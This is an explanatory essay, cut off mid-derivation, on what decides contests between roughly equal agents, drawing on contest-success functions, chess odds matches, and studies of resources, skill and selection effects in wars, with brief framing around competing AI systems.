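# What Decides Contests Between Roughly Equally Capable Agents, Besides Intelligence

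## What an equal contest is and how to measure an advantage

A contest is a situation in which two or more agents spend effort or resources to win something they cannot all have. Examples include two firms competing for one contract, two armies at war, two rutting stags and two chess players. Economists study many such cases with the same set of tools. *Contest functions* (Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2013) lists advertising, lobbying, patent races, lawsuits, wars, election campaigns and sport among the applications.

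Often the more capable side wins. Capability here means an agent's skill at finding and carrying out good plans, not its resources or position. Two agents are roughly equal if nobody would expect either to win clearly when everything except capability is the same. Chess players approximate this test by playing a long match and swapping colours after each game. The definition allows for small differences in capability because no two real agents match exactly.

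When capability is about even, something else has to decide. The main candidates are these:

- Resources are whatever an agent can spend, such as money, soldiers, energy or computing power. Two equally good cooks open restaurants on the same street, and one of them has the savings to survive a bad first year.
- Copies are separate units acting for the same side, each about as capable as the others. In a treasure hunt, a team of six covers more ground than a team of three.
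- Speed is how quickly an agent observes, decides and acts, and it includes the advantage of moving first. Two buyers spot the same underpriced flat, and the one who phones first gets it.
- Persistence is how long an agent will and can bear the costs before giving up. Two neighbours dispute a strip of garden, and only one is prepared to pay a solicitor for three years.
- Access is the ability to reach and use something needed to compete. Of two equally good bakers, one has a licence for the Saturday market.
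- Position is where an agent stands relative to others. The driver already in the parking space has an advantage over the driver waiting for it.

These overlap with each other and with capability. A company with more computing power can run more copies of an AI model, run the model faster, or train a better one. In the last case, its resources have turned into capability.

The question has become practical for AI because the leading models now score close together, and cheaper models are not far behind. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) notes that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have matched expensive proprietary ones, often within a year. If several companies or governments run systems of similar skill, nobody can tell from the systems' cleverness which owner will prevail.

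### From effort to odds

Comparing the candidates takes a common measure. Economists use a contest success function, a formula that turns each side's effort into its chance of winning. The most common version comes from Gordon Tullock, an economist who in 1980 was studying how people spend money to win favours from governments. For two sides, A and B:

A's chance of winning = x_A^r / (x_A^r + x_B^r)

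Here x_A and x_B are the amounts each side puts in. The exponent r is the contest's decisiveness, meaning how strongly a small advantage shifts the odds. Suppose A has twice B's resources and both sides put in everything they have. At r = 1, A's chance of winning is 2/(2 + 1), or 67%. At r = 2 it is 4/(4 + 1), or 80%, and at r = 5 it is 32/(32 + 1), or 97%. A's chances with other leads are as follows.

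| A's resources compared with B's | A's chance at r = 1 | at r = 2 | at r = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% more | 52% | 55% | 62% |
| 50% more | 60% | 69% | 88% |
| Twice as much | 67% | 80% | 97% |
| Three times as much | 75% | 90% | 99.6% |

A raffle has r = 1, because someone with twice as many tickets as another person is twice as likely to win. As r falls towards zero, the contest approaches a coin toss. As r grows without limit, it approaches an all-pay auction, in which everyone pays their bid and the highest bidder wins, even if only by a penny.

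Jia and colleagues describe contests in which each side's performance is its effort multiplied by a random shock, and the better performance wins. For one particular family of shocks, the winning chances follow Tullock's formula exactly, and the exponent r measures how tightly the shocks cluster, so a low r means a noisy contest. The formula can also include advantages that don't come from effort. Multiplying A's term by a number above 1 gives A an edge even at equal effort. Economists have used this variant for lawsuits and political campaigns, and it would work equally well for high ground in a battle.

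Only the ratio of efforts matters in Tullock's version, so 2 against 1 gives the same odds as 2,000 against 1,000. The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1989 that this is one of two families of formulas, and that in the other the odds depend on the difference between the efforts. A side that makes no effort against an opponent that makes some is certain to lose under the ratio formula but keeps some chance under the usual difference formula.

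There is no reason to expect r to be the same in all contests, and much of the disagreement about what decides contests between equals is about how large r is. If one side has 50% more computing power, someone who thinks that side would almost always win is assuming an r of about 5 or more, while someone who thinks the other side would still win two times in five is assuming r = 1.

Theory does not settle this. Modellers often keep r at or below 1 because this guarantees that the equations have a convenient kind of solution, not because anyone has measured r. Measurements are scarce because researchers can rarely observe effort directly and have no good unit for morale or logistics. Effort also changes with the score. When Hao Jia compared contest formulas on professional basketball results, he had to exclude every game in which one team led by 20 points or more after three quarters, because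 coaches then tend to rest their best players.

Board games between computer programs avoid most of this, because the experimenter sets the effort. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) trained programs to play Hex, in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. A program with twice its opponent's computing power won about two-thirds of the time, as r = 1 predicts. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) found that playing strength in Connect Four and Pentago also follows a power law in computing power, with similar exponents for the two games. But in all three games the extra computing power made the programs play better, so the exponent describes how resources increase capability, not what they do for players who are already equally good.

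### Why everything else weighs more as skills converge

The best-known argument on this point comes from baseball, where a batting average of .400 means a hit in 40% of a player's official attempts. According to The New York Review of Books, Ted Williams averaged .406 in 1941, the first player to pass .400 since 1930. Nobody has done it over a full major-league season since, and the obvious explanation is that hitters got worse.

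Stephen Jay Gould, a palaeontologist, argued the reverse, first in a 1983 essay for Vanity Fair and later in the book *Full House*. The league average has stayed near .260, as the Star Tribune (1996) reported, because pitchers and fielders improved along with the batters, but the spread around that average shrank. In an invented example with an average of .260 and a standard deviation of .040, a .400 season lies 3.5 standard deviations above the average, and about one player-season in 4,300 reaches it. If the standard deviation falls to .030, the figure becomes about one in 650,000, so .400 seasons almost disappear even though hitters have not got worse.

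The shrinking spread does not by itself prove Gould's explanation. *Comparing baseball players across eras via novel Full House Modeling* (2022) lists racial integration, salaries, training methods, travel and medical technology among the changes between eras. Some of these widened the pool of talent, which is part of Gould's explanation, but others could have affected the spread for reasons that have little to do with skill.

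The investment strategist Michael Mauboussin generalized the idea and called it the paradox of skill. He said in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton that when skill and luck both shape results, luck becomes more important as skill improves. This holds only if the gaps in skill between players narrow, which tends to happen as players approach a limit or learn from each other. If every player improved by the same amount, the gaps would stay the same and skill would explain as much as before.

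Suppose a result is the sum of a skill gap and other factors, such as luck and resources, and that the two are independent, so their variances add. If skill gaps have a standard deviation of 10 and the other factors have one of 5, the total variance is 10² + 5² = 125, and the other factors account for 25/125, or 20%, of it. If the standard deviation of skill gaps shrinks to 2 and the other factors don't change, the total variance is 2² + 5² = 29, and the other factors account for 25/29, or 86%.

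In Mauboussin's version, "everything else" is luck. In a contest between firms or armies, it also includes money, numbers, timing and the other candidate factors, which the sum above does not separate. That 86% could be mostly luck or mostly one side's larger budget. So showing that two agents are equally skilled does not show that luck decides their contest.

Telling the two apart takes a lot of data. In *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look*, Flick, Jensen and colleagues (2026) had the chess program Stockfish play 17,400 games against itself, each starting with one of ten set first moves or, in half of the games, one of ten set replies. Each opening got 290 games at each of three strength settings. The leading opening changed from setting to setting, and twice the leader was ahead by only a single game. In simulations where the true win rates of ten openings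 differed with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the top-ranked opening after 290 games was actually the best one only 44% of the time. Raising that to 80% took about 5,000 games per opening. In Connect Four, 290 games per column were plenty to detect a larger effect: starting in the centre column won 63% of games, against about 41% for the other columns.

A historian of wars has far fewer cases than 5,000 and cannot replay any of them. An advantage that raises the chance of winning from 50% to 53% could therefore matter a good deal over many contests without being visible in the historical record.

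### Pricing one advantage in units of another

Chess is the best place to see how one factor trades against another, because players have a common currency in the Elo rating, named after Arpad Elo, who devised it. The formula gives player A's expected score against player B, with a win counting 1 and a draw one half:

A's expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

R_A and R_B are the ratings. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 76%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. If a player's strength is defined as 10^(R/400), the Elo formula is Tullock's formula with r = 1. Resource leads can therefore be converted to Elo points. Doubling one's resources adds about 120 points in a contest where r = 1, 241 where r = 2 and 602 where r = 5.

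*Sonas Final Report as of 11 JAN 2024* (Sonas, 2024) found that favourites with a 200-point lead had scored 68% over the previous five years, well short of the 76% the curve predicts. FIDE, the international chess federation, compressed its ratings that March to correct the mismatch. Sometimes no set of Elo ratings can fit the results, as happened when Flick and colleagues played Stockfish's strength settings against each other. The middle setting won all 200 of its games against the lowest. The highest setting scored 94% against the middle one, but also only 94% against the lowest, losing 18 games to it.

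Still, rating points are good enough to measure the smallest advantage in chess, which is White's advantage from moving first. In *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, Berg analyzed about 2.1 million games between players rated at least 2000 and estimated this advantage at about 35 points, which gives White a 55% score between equals. For engines stronger than any human, he found about 39 points. In *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*, Milvang (2024) used 7.67 million games and found that the advantage grows with skill, from 19 points where the two players' average rating was 1800 to 36 where it was 2400. Better players apparently benefit more from moving first. Stockfish's games against itself do not show this pattern, since White's estimated score fell from 53% to 52% as the setting rose, but Flick and colleagues lacked the separate draw counts needed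 to be sure.

An Elo advantage can be expressed as an advantage in resources. White's 35-point advantage from moving first multiplies its odds of winning by 1.22. If the odds in chess were proportional to computing power, as Jones found for Hex, a program playing Black could offset that advantage with 22% more computing power. The more decisive a resource is, the less extra a player needs to offset a given advantage, so if r were 5, 4% more would be enough.

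Equal contests often end in a draw when the rules allow one, especially when both sides are highly skilled. In Berg's data, equally rated humans drew between 35% and 55% of their games and equally rated engines drew between 46% and 84%, with draws becoming more common as ratings rose.

Recent chess matches also give some idea of how much pieces and thinking time are worth. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess engine far stronger than any human. Volunteers, including the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, run versions of it that start the game without a piece, which is called giving odds. In blitz, where each side has a few minutes for the whole game, even elite players often lose to these versions. Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best blitz players in the world, lost 14–2 when the engine started without a knight and 9.5–4.5 when it started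 without a rook. He drew a match at an even faster time limit when it started without its queen.

Grandmasters playing with an extra knight did better when they had more time. Awonder Liang played 14 such games, and Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) gives his record as one win, seven draws and six losses. All six losses came in the ten games played at three minutes plus two seconds a move, and he was unbeaten in the other four. Joel Benjamin then played with the same advantage at classical speed, meaning hours per game, and led 4–3 with one game left, as Kaufman reported in the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025).

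An event in Jerusalem in November 2025 gives a rough estimate of the effect of extra thinking time. The human players had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move, while the engine moved at blitz speed and, in 31 of the games, started without a rook. It won 18 of those games, drew 8 and lost 5. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) converts this result to a rating of 2321. Against top-50 grandmasters in blitz, with the same rook missing, the engine's results had corresponded to 2909. The humans' extra thinking time therefore lowered the engine's rating by almost 600 points, about the same effect as doubling one side's resources at r = 5. Kaufman estimates that at classical speed the engine without a rook would be an even match for an opponent rated about 2400 (typical of an international master, the title below grandmaster), and without a knight for one rated about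 2600. Cutting the 90 minutes to 45 adds about 100 points to each figure.

These estimates are rough. With only thirty-one games, the margin of error is roughly a hundred points either way. Many of the Jerusalem players were teenagers whose ratings probably lagged behind their strength, and the two groups of opponents were hundreds of points apart. The direction is hardly in doubt, though. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a blitz challenge in which the engine gave up its queen in return for a knight. The engine's results were more than 100 points better at the fastest time limits than when players had three minutes plus one second a move. Practice may explain some of that gap, since most of the slower games came later. Only one player, Jeffery Xiong, finished ahead of the engine, by 20 to 14.

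These matches measure how much material it takes to offset a gap in capability, so they don't show that skill beats material. Kaufman calls the queen-for-knight starting position resignable, and between two equal masters it would be, because the queen would decide nearly every game. The engine survives because it is far more capable than its opponents.

*Search-contempt* (2025) reports that with the standard search method, the engine got better at odds play as it examined more positions per move, but only up to around 800 positions when it lacked a queen, 10,000 when it lacked a rook and 20,000 when it lacked a knight. Beyond those limits the exponent was zero or negative, and the engine's style drifted towards that of ordinary top engines, which are worse at playing from behind. Further improvement had to come from using the same computing power differently, and a different search method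 gained the engine another 150 points against humans online.

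## The view that resources decide, tested on two centuries of wars

The simplest answer is that between equally capable sides, the one with more resources wins. Scholars of international relations call this view materialism, and it rests on an argument about competition. States that fight badly lose territory, disappear, or imitate whoever beat them. After enough wars, the survivors all use their soldiers and money about equally well, but they still differ in how many soldiers and how much money they have. Theorists who describe states as billiard balls or "like units" have something like this in mind.

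The argument allows for bad armies. It only requires that nobody keeps a lead in method for long. Germany took three years to build its own version of HMS Dreadnought, the British battleship that made older ones obsolete in 1906, and the Soviet Union took four years to follow the first American nuclear explosion. (Where rivals cannot copy what works, the assumption known as strategy-stealing fails, and this argument fails with it.)

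Tullock's formula can express the claim if each side's resources x get a multiplier s for how well that side uses them:

A's chance of winning = (s_A x_A)^r / ((s_A x_A)^r + (s_B x_B)^r)

When s_A and s_B are equal, they cancel, and only the ratio of resources remains. A materialist believes that these multipliers are usually close and that r is high enough for a lead in resources to noticeably affect who wins.

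### The Second World War

Materialists like to cite the Second World War, mostly using numbers worked out by the economic historian Mark Harrison. In the opening chapter of *The economics of World War II*, Harrison (1998) notes that in 1938 the Anglo-French alliance and its colonies held nearly 700 million people, a third of the world's population. Most of them were poor and lived far from Europe, and Britain and France could not raise armoured divisions from them. The great powers' own economies are a better guide to what each side could put into the war. The table shows the sum of Harrison's estimates for the great powers fighting at each date, in billions of dollars at 1990 prices, with Austria counted as part of Germany.

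| Date | Great powers at war | Allied output | Axis output | Allied output ÷ Axis output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 1939 | Britain, France v Germany | 486 | 411 | 1.2 |
| After June 1940 | Britain v Germany, Italy | 316 | 561 | 0.6 |
| After June 1941 | Britain, Soviet Union v Germany, Italy | 703 | 585 | 1.2 |
| 1942 | United States, Britain, Soviet Union v Germany, Italy, Japan | 1,862 | 786 | 2.4 |
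| 1944 | United States, Britain, Soviet Union v Germany, Japan | 2,207 | 655 | 3.4 |

The figures cover whole years and leave out colonies, smaller allies and occupied countries. Adding occupied France to the Axis side would lower the 1942 ratio from 2.4 to about 2.1. The Soviet figures printed in the book contain a spreadsheet error, according to Harrison's web page for the data, *Economics of WW2*, so the table uses the corrected ones.

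The early Axis victories look like weaker evidence against the view that resources decide wars when we compare only the countries that were fighting at the time. Between the fall of France and the invasion of the Soviet Union, Germany and Italy had larger economies than their opponents. But France fell in six weeks to an opponent with slightly less output than the Allies, so output did not decide that campaign. According to Harrison, economic factors mattered less than military ones until about the end of 1941, or into 1942, and mattered more after that.

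The split arises because output takes time to become weapons. A country attacked by surprise has to fight with the army it has, whatever its factories could build in three years. Germany and Japan both relied on this, and it stopped working when some of their victims survived the first attack. The Channel protected Britain, while the Soviet Union had a great deal of land to lose and moved much of its industry east as it retreated. The American economy was out of reach, and its real GDP grew by 72% between 1940 and 1945, according to CEPR's *The economics of the second world war*. From 1942 to 1944, the three big Allies built nearly three times as many combat aircraft as Germany, Italy and Japan, and more than four times as many tanks.

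The case is less tidy than the ratios suggest, partly because states differ in how much they can get out of an economy of a given size. In 1942 the Soviet economy was only about three-fifths the size of Germany's, yet over the next three years of fighting the Soviet Union built more than twice as many tanks. It put a very large share of its reduced output into the war and concentrated on a few standard designs, while American and British supplies filled gaps and Allied bombers kept much of the German air force at home.

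The resource ratios of 1942 and 1944 also depend on who was in the war, which Axis decisions partly determined. Hitler chose to invade the Soviet Union in June 1941 and to declare war on the United States that December. A better planner with the same factories might have faced a much smaller coalition. So part of what looks like a victory of resources resulted from bad strategy, which is a matter of capability.

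The side with more resources overall also won the First World War. The Allies mobilized 41 million soldiers against the Central Powers' 25.6 million, and built twice as many machine guns and 2.6 times as many aircraft, although the Central Powers made more artillery pieces (82,400 against 59,900). But two wars are too few to estimate how often the larger side wins.

### Counting what a state can spend

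Testing this idea on many wars requires a measure of resources that works for both Prussia in 1866 and Iraq in 1991. Most researchers use the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), from the Correlates of War project. A state's score is the average of its shares of six world totals: military personnel, military spending, iron and steel production, energy consumption, total population and urban population. A state with 10% of the world's soldiers, 15% of its military spending, 5% of its iron and steel production, 5% of its energy consumption, 20% of its people and 11% of its city dwellers would score 66/6, or 11%.

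The index is widely used in the field. *The Balance of Power and War*, a textbook chapter, counts about 1,200 results for "CINC score" on Google Scholar since 2000, and *Not All Bonds Are Created Equal* (2025) still uses it to model disputes between states. An obvious weakness is that two of its six components count people, but none subtracts what those people need. The index also counts energy consumption, so a steelworks that burns twice as much coal as a foreign rival to make the same amount of steel adds more to its country's score. By 2007, CINC gave China about 20% of the world's capabilities and the United States 14%, although the United States was spending several times as much on its military.

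In *The Power of Nations*, the political scientist Michael Beckley (2018) blames this on confusing gross resources with net resources. Gross resources are everything a country has, while net resources are what remains after it has fed its people, kept its industries running and policed its own territory. Only net resources are available for a fight with another country. No historical dataset records them directly, so Beckley approximates them by multiplying GDP by GDP per head. If two countries have the same GDP but one has four times as many people, the more populous country gets a quarter of the other's score.

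Britain and China in the nineteenth century are the standard illustration. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that in 1870 China's output was almost twice Britain's, at about $190 billion against $100 billion in 1990 prices. Output per head was $530 in China and $3,190 in Britain. Multiplying total output by output per head puts Britain ahead by more than three to one, which fits the outcomes of the two countries' conflicts far better than total output alone.

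Subtracting the cost of keeping everyone alive from GDP gives a similar picture. The textbook chapter describes this measure, surplus domestic product, which Anders, Fariss and Markowitz proposed in 2020. If bare subsistence costs $400 a head, a common assumption with Maddison's figures, China had a surplus of about $47 billion in 1870 and Britain had one of about $88 billion.

The illustration works less well for earlier dates. By the same estimates, China led Britain by about two to one on Beckley's measure in 1820, and the countries were level around 1850. But Britain won the First Opium War in 1842, using steamships and modern guns against an army that still relied heavily on matchlocks. Estimates of Chinese output in those decades are rough, so this hardly refutes the view that resources decide. Still, better weapons and organization explain more of Britain's first victory than a larger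 surplus does.

People also disagree about whether to measure resources at all. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes one group that is satisfied with a lead on the usual metrics if others accept it, another that wants to see obedience won through coercion, and a third that regards open coercion as a sign of failure and looks for influence instead. Using wars as the test means taking a side in this dispute, because it checks whether a lead on the metrics predicts who gets their way when the two sides fight.

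### How often the better-supplied side won

Beckley checked whether the side with more of a given resource won in each of 54 two-sided wars and 276 lesser disputes between 1816 and 2010.

| Measure | Wars in which the side with more won | Lesser disputes in which it won |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | 68% | 64% |
| CINC | 70% | 64% |
| GDP × GDP per head | 78% | 70% |

All of these measures beat a coin toss by more than chance would explain. Their ranking is less certain, at least for wars. The difference between 68% and 78% of 54 wars is about five wars, so coding a handful of cases differently would remove it. The six-point gap in the 276 disputes amounts to about 17 cases, which is better evidence for the ranking. Restricting the test to two-sided contests makes it clear whose resources to count, but it excludes the world wars and other coalition wars, in which resources had the longest time to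 affect the outcome.

These percentages alone are not enough to calculate the decisiveness exponent r, because they count a 5% lead in resources the same as a twentyfold lead. If the richer side typically had twice the other's resources, winning 70% of the time would imply an r of about 1.2. If it typically had five times as much, the same 70% would imply an r of about 0.5, which means that resources had a rather weak effect.

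*Prediction, Proxies, and Power* (Carroll and Kenkel 2019), published a year after Beckley's article, seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It found that the capability ratio, one side's CINC score divided by the sum of both sides' scores, was "barely better than random guessing" at predicting how militarized disputes end. Carroll and Kenkel then used the same underlying data to build a replacement, the Dispute Outcome Expectations (DOE) score, which did about ten times better.

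Kenkel and Carroll used the components of each state's CINC score separately instead of averaging them into one number. Some of the historical records have gaps, so they filled these in several times with plausible values, a technique called multiple imputation. They then trained a range of machine-learning models on the completed data and combined them into an ensemble, according to the notes to their published replication files. For any two countries in any year, including pairs that never fought, the ensemble gives the probability that each side would win a dispute and the probability that neither would.

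The last of those possibilities explains most of the apparent disagreement with Beckley. A militarized dispute can be as small as a threat or the seizure of a fishing boat, and most end with no winner. Beckley looked only at cases that somebody won, while Carroll and Kenkel also tested how well the measure predicted stalemates.

In an invented example, 80 of 100 disputes end in stalemate and the side with the higher CINC score wins 64% of the other 20, as in Beckley's data. A forecaster who ignores power gives each dispute an 80% chance of stalemate and each side a 10% chance of winning. A forecaster who uses CINC keeps the 80% but gives the stronger side 12.8% and the weaker side 7.2%. Under a common scoring rule, which penalizes forecasters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome, the second forecaster's penalty is only about 1% smaller than the first's. So the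 side with the higher CINC score can win nearly two-thirds of decided disputes even though CINC is almost useless for predicting how a dispute will end.

Carroll and Kenkel's result is odd evidence against materialism, because their own score, DOE, also uses material data, mostly counts of soldiers, steel, energy and people, and predicts much better than CINC does. CINC's method of averaging six shares and comparing the totals failed. But DOE's success doesn't show that more is better either. A flexible model can give steel weight in 1914 but not in 1990, or predict that two weak and distant states will almost never reach a decisive result. Some of DOE's advantage over CINC may come from predicting whether anybody wins rather than who wins.

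For everyday research, the choice of measure may matter less than this suggests. *The Balance of Power and War* reports that the common measures all correlate strongly, so swapping one for another is unlikely to change most findings. When Carroll and Kenkel replaced the usual measure with DOE in 18 earlier analyses, the fit usually improved, but a better fit need not change the conclusions.

### The way forces fight

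Before the Gulf War of 1991, military analysts used the best available methods to forecast casualties. The most accurate forecast was three times the actual American losses, the next best was six times, and most were wrong by more than a factor of ten. The methods counted troops and weapons with some sophistication but, on one account, left out how differently the two armies would use them.

Stephen Biddle developed that account in the 2004 book *Military Power*. He argues that by the early twentieth century, artillery and machine guns had made it suicidal to move large groups of soldiers in the open. During the First World War, armies found an answer that Biddle calls the modern system. Soldiers spread out, use cover and concealment, and advance in small groups that make their own decisions. Other units fire to keep the enemy under cover, and infantry, armour and artillery each cover the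 others' weaknesses. At the level of whole campaigns, defenders arrange their forces in depth and hold reserves back, while attackers concentrate on a narrow front and leave few troops elsewhere.

All this is hard to do because it requires training, junior officers whom commanders trust to act alone, and a willingness to give up ground on purpose. An army that manages it hides from most of the enemy's firepower, so extra guns do little against it. In Biddle's theory, a material advantage therefore helps mainly against an opponent that fights badly and leaves itself exposed to fire, and better weapons widen the gap between armies that have mastered the modern system and those that have not.

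Biddle tested this on battles where materialism and his theory imply different outcomes. In the German spring offensive of March 1918, the two sides were not far apart in numbers across the Western Front and had similar technology, but the attackers used the new methods against British defences that crowded too many men near the front line. After three years in which offensives had gained only a few miles, the Germans advanced up to 40. In Operation Goodwood in July 1944, by contrast, three British armoured divisions attacked near Caen after a huge aerial bombardment, bunched together on a narrow front, and met a German defence several miles deep. They lost several hundred tanks and did not break through.

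Biddle also examined the 1991 tank battle of 73 Easting, using computer simulations that let analysts rerun the battle with one condition changed. Iraqi crews had put their tanks behind loose piles of sand, which did not stop American shells and showed gunners where to aim. They had also failed to post sentries to warn of an attack. American losses rose sharply in reruns without these errors, and also rose in reruns where the Americans had no thermal sights. The lopsided result therefore depended on both American technology and Iraqi mistakes, as the theory predicts.

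Biddle compared the standard measures of material strength with the outcomes of wars since 1900 and concluded that they predicted those outcomes no better than coin flips.

Beckley's reply, published in 2010, eight years before the study of wars and disputes, partly concerns what Biddle measured. Some of Biddle's tests compared casualty ratios, which show how well each soldier fights, with totals such as the size of the army. But there is no reason to expect a big army to be good man for man. States with many people and little capital tend to make up in numbers what they lack in equipment. In an old Finnish saying, one Finn is worth ten Russians, but the question is what happens when the eleventh arrives. A fair test of how well each soldier fights would use wealth per person instead of totals.

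Beckley took the data that Biddle and Stephen Long had used to study military effectiveness, covering 381 battles since 1900, and added GDP per head. The outcome measure was the attacker's casualties divided by the defender's. Biddle and Long had concluded that democracies owe most of their success in battle to education, culture and good relations between civilians and the military, rather than to democracy itself. Once Beckley controlled for economic development, culture and education no longer made a significant difference, democracy appeared to make armies slightly worse, and the side with the higher GDP per head consistently outfought the other.

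Beckley suggests that wealth helps because rich countries can build better equipment, keep it working and afford to train with it. One type of Soviet tank engine wore out within about 500 hours, so crews used it only once or twice a year. In the mid-1930s Fascist Italy spent more on defence than Britain, France or the United States, but it lacked the advanced economy needed to turn that money into good equipment. It had 2.8% of the world's manufacturing and entered the Second World War with obsolete aircraft and tanks weighing 3.5 tons.

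This is a good answer to the claim that culture or democracy wins battles, but a weaker one to Biddle's main theory, because it does not show that armies can do without the modern system. It offers an explanation for why only some armies master that system, and Beckley himself lists skill as one of the two ways wealth wins battles. Biddle and Beckley still disagree about what decides whether an army learns to fight well. Biddle thinks politics and organization decide it, whatever the country's income, while Beckley thinks income mainly decides it. Their statistics cannot fully separate these causes, since rich countries also tend to have stable governments and good schools.

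A favourable casualty ratio also doesn't guarantee victory. Trevor Dupuy, the retired American colonel whose organization compiled the original battle data, calculated that German ground troops in the Second World War inflicted casualties at about a 50% higher rate than the British and American troops facing them. If his figure is roughly right, Germany used its soldiers better but still lost to the side with more resources.

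### Whether skill cancels out

Biddle's theory may be compatible with the view that resources decide contests between equals. An army that digs in properly, spreads out and holds back reserves is finding a good plan and carrying it out, as a capable agent does. By the definition used here, two roughly equal agents would both do this. In the formula, the modern system is part of the multipliers s_A and s_B, which cancel.

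Suppose A uses each unit of its resources twice as well as B, but B has twice as many units. Their chances of winning are even at any value of r. If B then learns to fight as well as A, its chance rises to 67% at r = 1 and 80% at r = 2, though neither side's resources have changed. Most of Biddle's examples are of the first situation, in which one side fights well and the other badly. They show that skill can beat numbers, which is compatible with the view that resources decide contests between equally skilled sides.

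The same point is a problem for the materialist view. GDP per head is high in countries that organize work well, so it partly measures how effectively a population turns effort into results, which is close to what capability means. The winner scored higher on Beckley's combined measure in 78% of wars, and on plain GDP in 68%. Some of that improvement may come from allowing for what people consume, and some from including a rough measure of competence. Plain GDP is closer to a pure count of resources, so its 68% is, if anything, the more relevant number here.

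Even when equal skill cancels out, it could still affect the contest by changing r. On the Western Front from 1915 to 1917, both sides had learned to defend far better than either could attack, and attackers with far more shells than the defenders gained only a few miles. Doubling the number of guns helps less when both sides hide and dig in well than when both stand in the open. r may therefore be lower in any single battle between two skilled armies than in one between two clumsy ones.

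Over a long war, small advantages add up. When r = 1, a side with 22% more resources has a 55% chance of winning each battle. If the war consists of 101 such battles and goes to whoever wins the most, that side wins the war about 84% of the time. Treated as a single contest, the war has an r above 8. Real battles are not independent, because the loser of one has fewer men for the next, and this usually makes an early advantage count for more. The arithmetic fits Harrison's division of the Second World War fairly well. The smaller economy can win a six-week campaign, which is equivalent to one or two battles in this model, but it is less likely to win four years of fighting on several fronts, which is equivalent to a great many.

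Resources also have to reach the fighting. *Deficiency of Disparity*, a Marine Corps University article whose cases include the Russo-Japanese War and the wars in Afghanistan and Ukraine, argues against using CINC and GDP to predict particular conflicts. It emphasizes doctrine, readiness, geography and the ability to project power over a distance. Doctrine is a form of skill, so it would cancel out between equally capable sides, but the effect of distance would remain. In 1904 Russia had a much larger army than Japan, but its troops in Manchuria had to be supplied by a single-track railway thousands of miles long. In February 2022 Russia's economy was roughly nine times the size of Ukraine's, and Russia still failed to take Kyiv. Its poor plan was a matter of capability, but it also sent only a fraction of its resources, along a few roads, against people defending their own capital. The x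 in the formula has to be what a side brings to the contest, but statistics on wars almost always use what it has at home.

### The wars that did not happen

Every test so far uses contests that somebody chose to fight. Governments can assess an opponent's forces as well as researchers can, and a government that expects to lose badly will usually give way before fighting. Denmark surrendered within hours of Germany's invasion on 9 April 1940. The year before, Czechoslovakia, already dismembered and without allies, let German troops march in. Resources decided both outcomes almost entirely, but a dataset that requires a minimum number of battle deaths can leave out both.

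This selection effect can make resources look much less important than they are. Imagine 1,000 quarrels between states, half of them between sides with a four-to-one gap in resources and half between sides only 10% apart, with r = 2. If all of them led to war, the side with more resources would win 94% of the lopsided wars and 55% of the close ones, or 74% overall. Now suppose that only 2% of the lopsided quarrels lead to war, against 20% of the close ones. That gives 10 lopsided wars and 100 close ones, and the side with more resources wins 58% of them. A researcher looking at those 110 wars would conclude that resources hardly matter, even though a side with a fourfold advantage wins 94% of the time.

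The selection effect is stronger if the few weak states that do fight have a reason to, such as a secret ally, unusual determination or a better army than anyone realizes. Then the stronger side wins fewer than 94% of the lopsided wars too. By some counts the materially weaker side has won about half of all modern wars, often by outlasting an opponent that cared less. Beckley's 2010 article treats that figure as what selection would produce.

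Erik Gartzke's 1999 article "War Is in the Error Term" pushed the reasoning further. It builds on James Fearon's bargaining model, in which both sides would prefer a deal that reflects their chances to a costly war with the same result. Anything both sides can see, such as the number of tanks, goes into the terms of the deal, so the variables that are easy to measure affect who concedes what before any war starts. War results from what the two sides cannot see about each other, such as how much punishment the other will take. Researchers usually cannot see that either, so Gartzke argues that the causes of particular wars end up, almost by construction, in a statistical model's error term, the part of the result that the measured variables leave unexplained.

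The strength of the effect in practice is harder to determine. The premise that lopsided quarrels seldom become wars is plausible but has surprisingly little support in CINC data. *The Balance of Power and War* analyzed pairs of states from 1816 to 2014, allowing for distance, shared borders and the presence of a major power. Unequal pairs were less likely to enter a confrontation, as the premise requires, but the predicted difference was negligible. In a version of the analysis that took into account which state started the confrontation, the more powerful state was slightly more likely to be the one that started it.

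The hypothetical fighting rates of 2% and 20% are therefore probably too far apart. With rates of 5% and 10%, the side with more resources would win 68% of the wars, not far below the 74% it would win if every quarrel led to war.

Selection also distorts some comparisons less than others. Beckley compares GDP with GDP times GDP per head on the same filtered sample of 54 wars, so the ranking of the two measures is more trustworthy than either percentage. Selection is also less of a problem for battles than for wars, because a commander under attack often cannot decline to fight.

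A materialist who attributes every upset to selection still needs evidence that weaker states gave way without fighting, on terms that matched the balance of resources. These cases are much harder to count than wars, because a government that expects to lose may never make the demand that would have started the dispute.

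## The view that numbers and copies decide

The same budget can pay for a few expensive units or many cheap ones, and a total such as GDP doesn't show which. The difference could matter a great deal, because five soldiers can all shoot at one enemy, who can only shoot back at one of them at a time. Frederick Lanchester, an English engineer, expressed this mathematically in his 1916 book *Aircraft in Warfare*. In Russia, M. Osipov had published similar equations in 1915 after studying the results of many historical battles.

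### The square law and the linear law

Suppose that every unit can shoot at any enemy unit and picks a new target whenever the old one falls. Each side then loses units at a rate that depends only on how many enemies are shooting and how good they are:

dA/dt = −bB

dB/dt = −aA

A and B are the numbers of units each side has left. One unit of side A destroys a enemy units per hour, and one unit of side B destroys b. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, solves the pair by dividing one equation by the other, which removes time and leaves dA/dB = bB/(aA). Rearranging gives aA dA = bB dB, and integrating both sides gives

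aA² − bB² = constant

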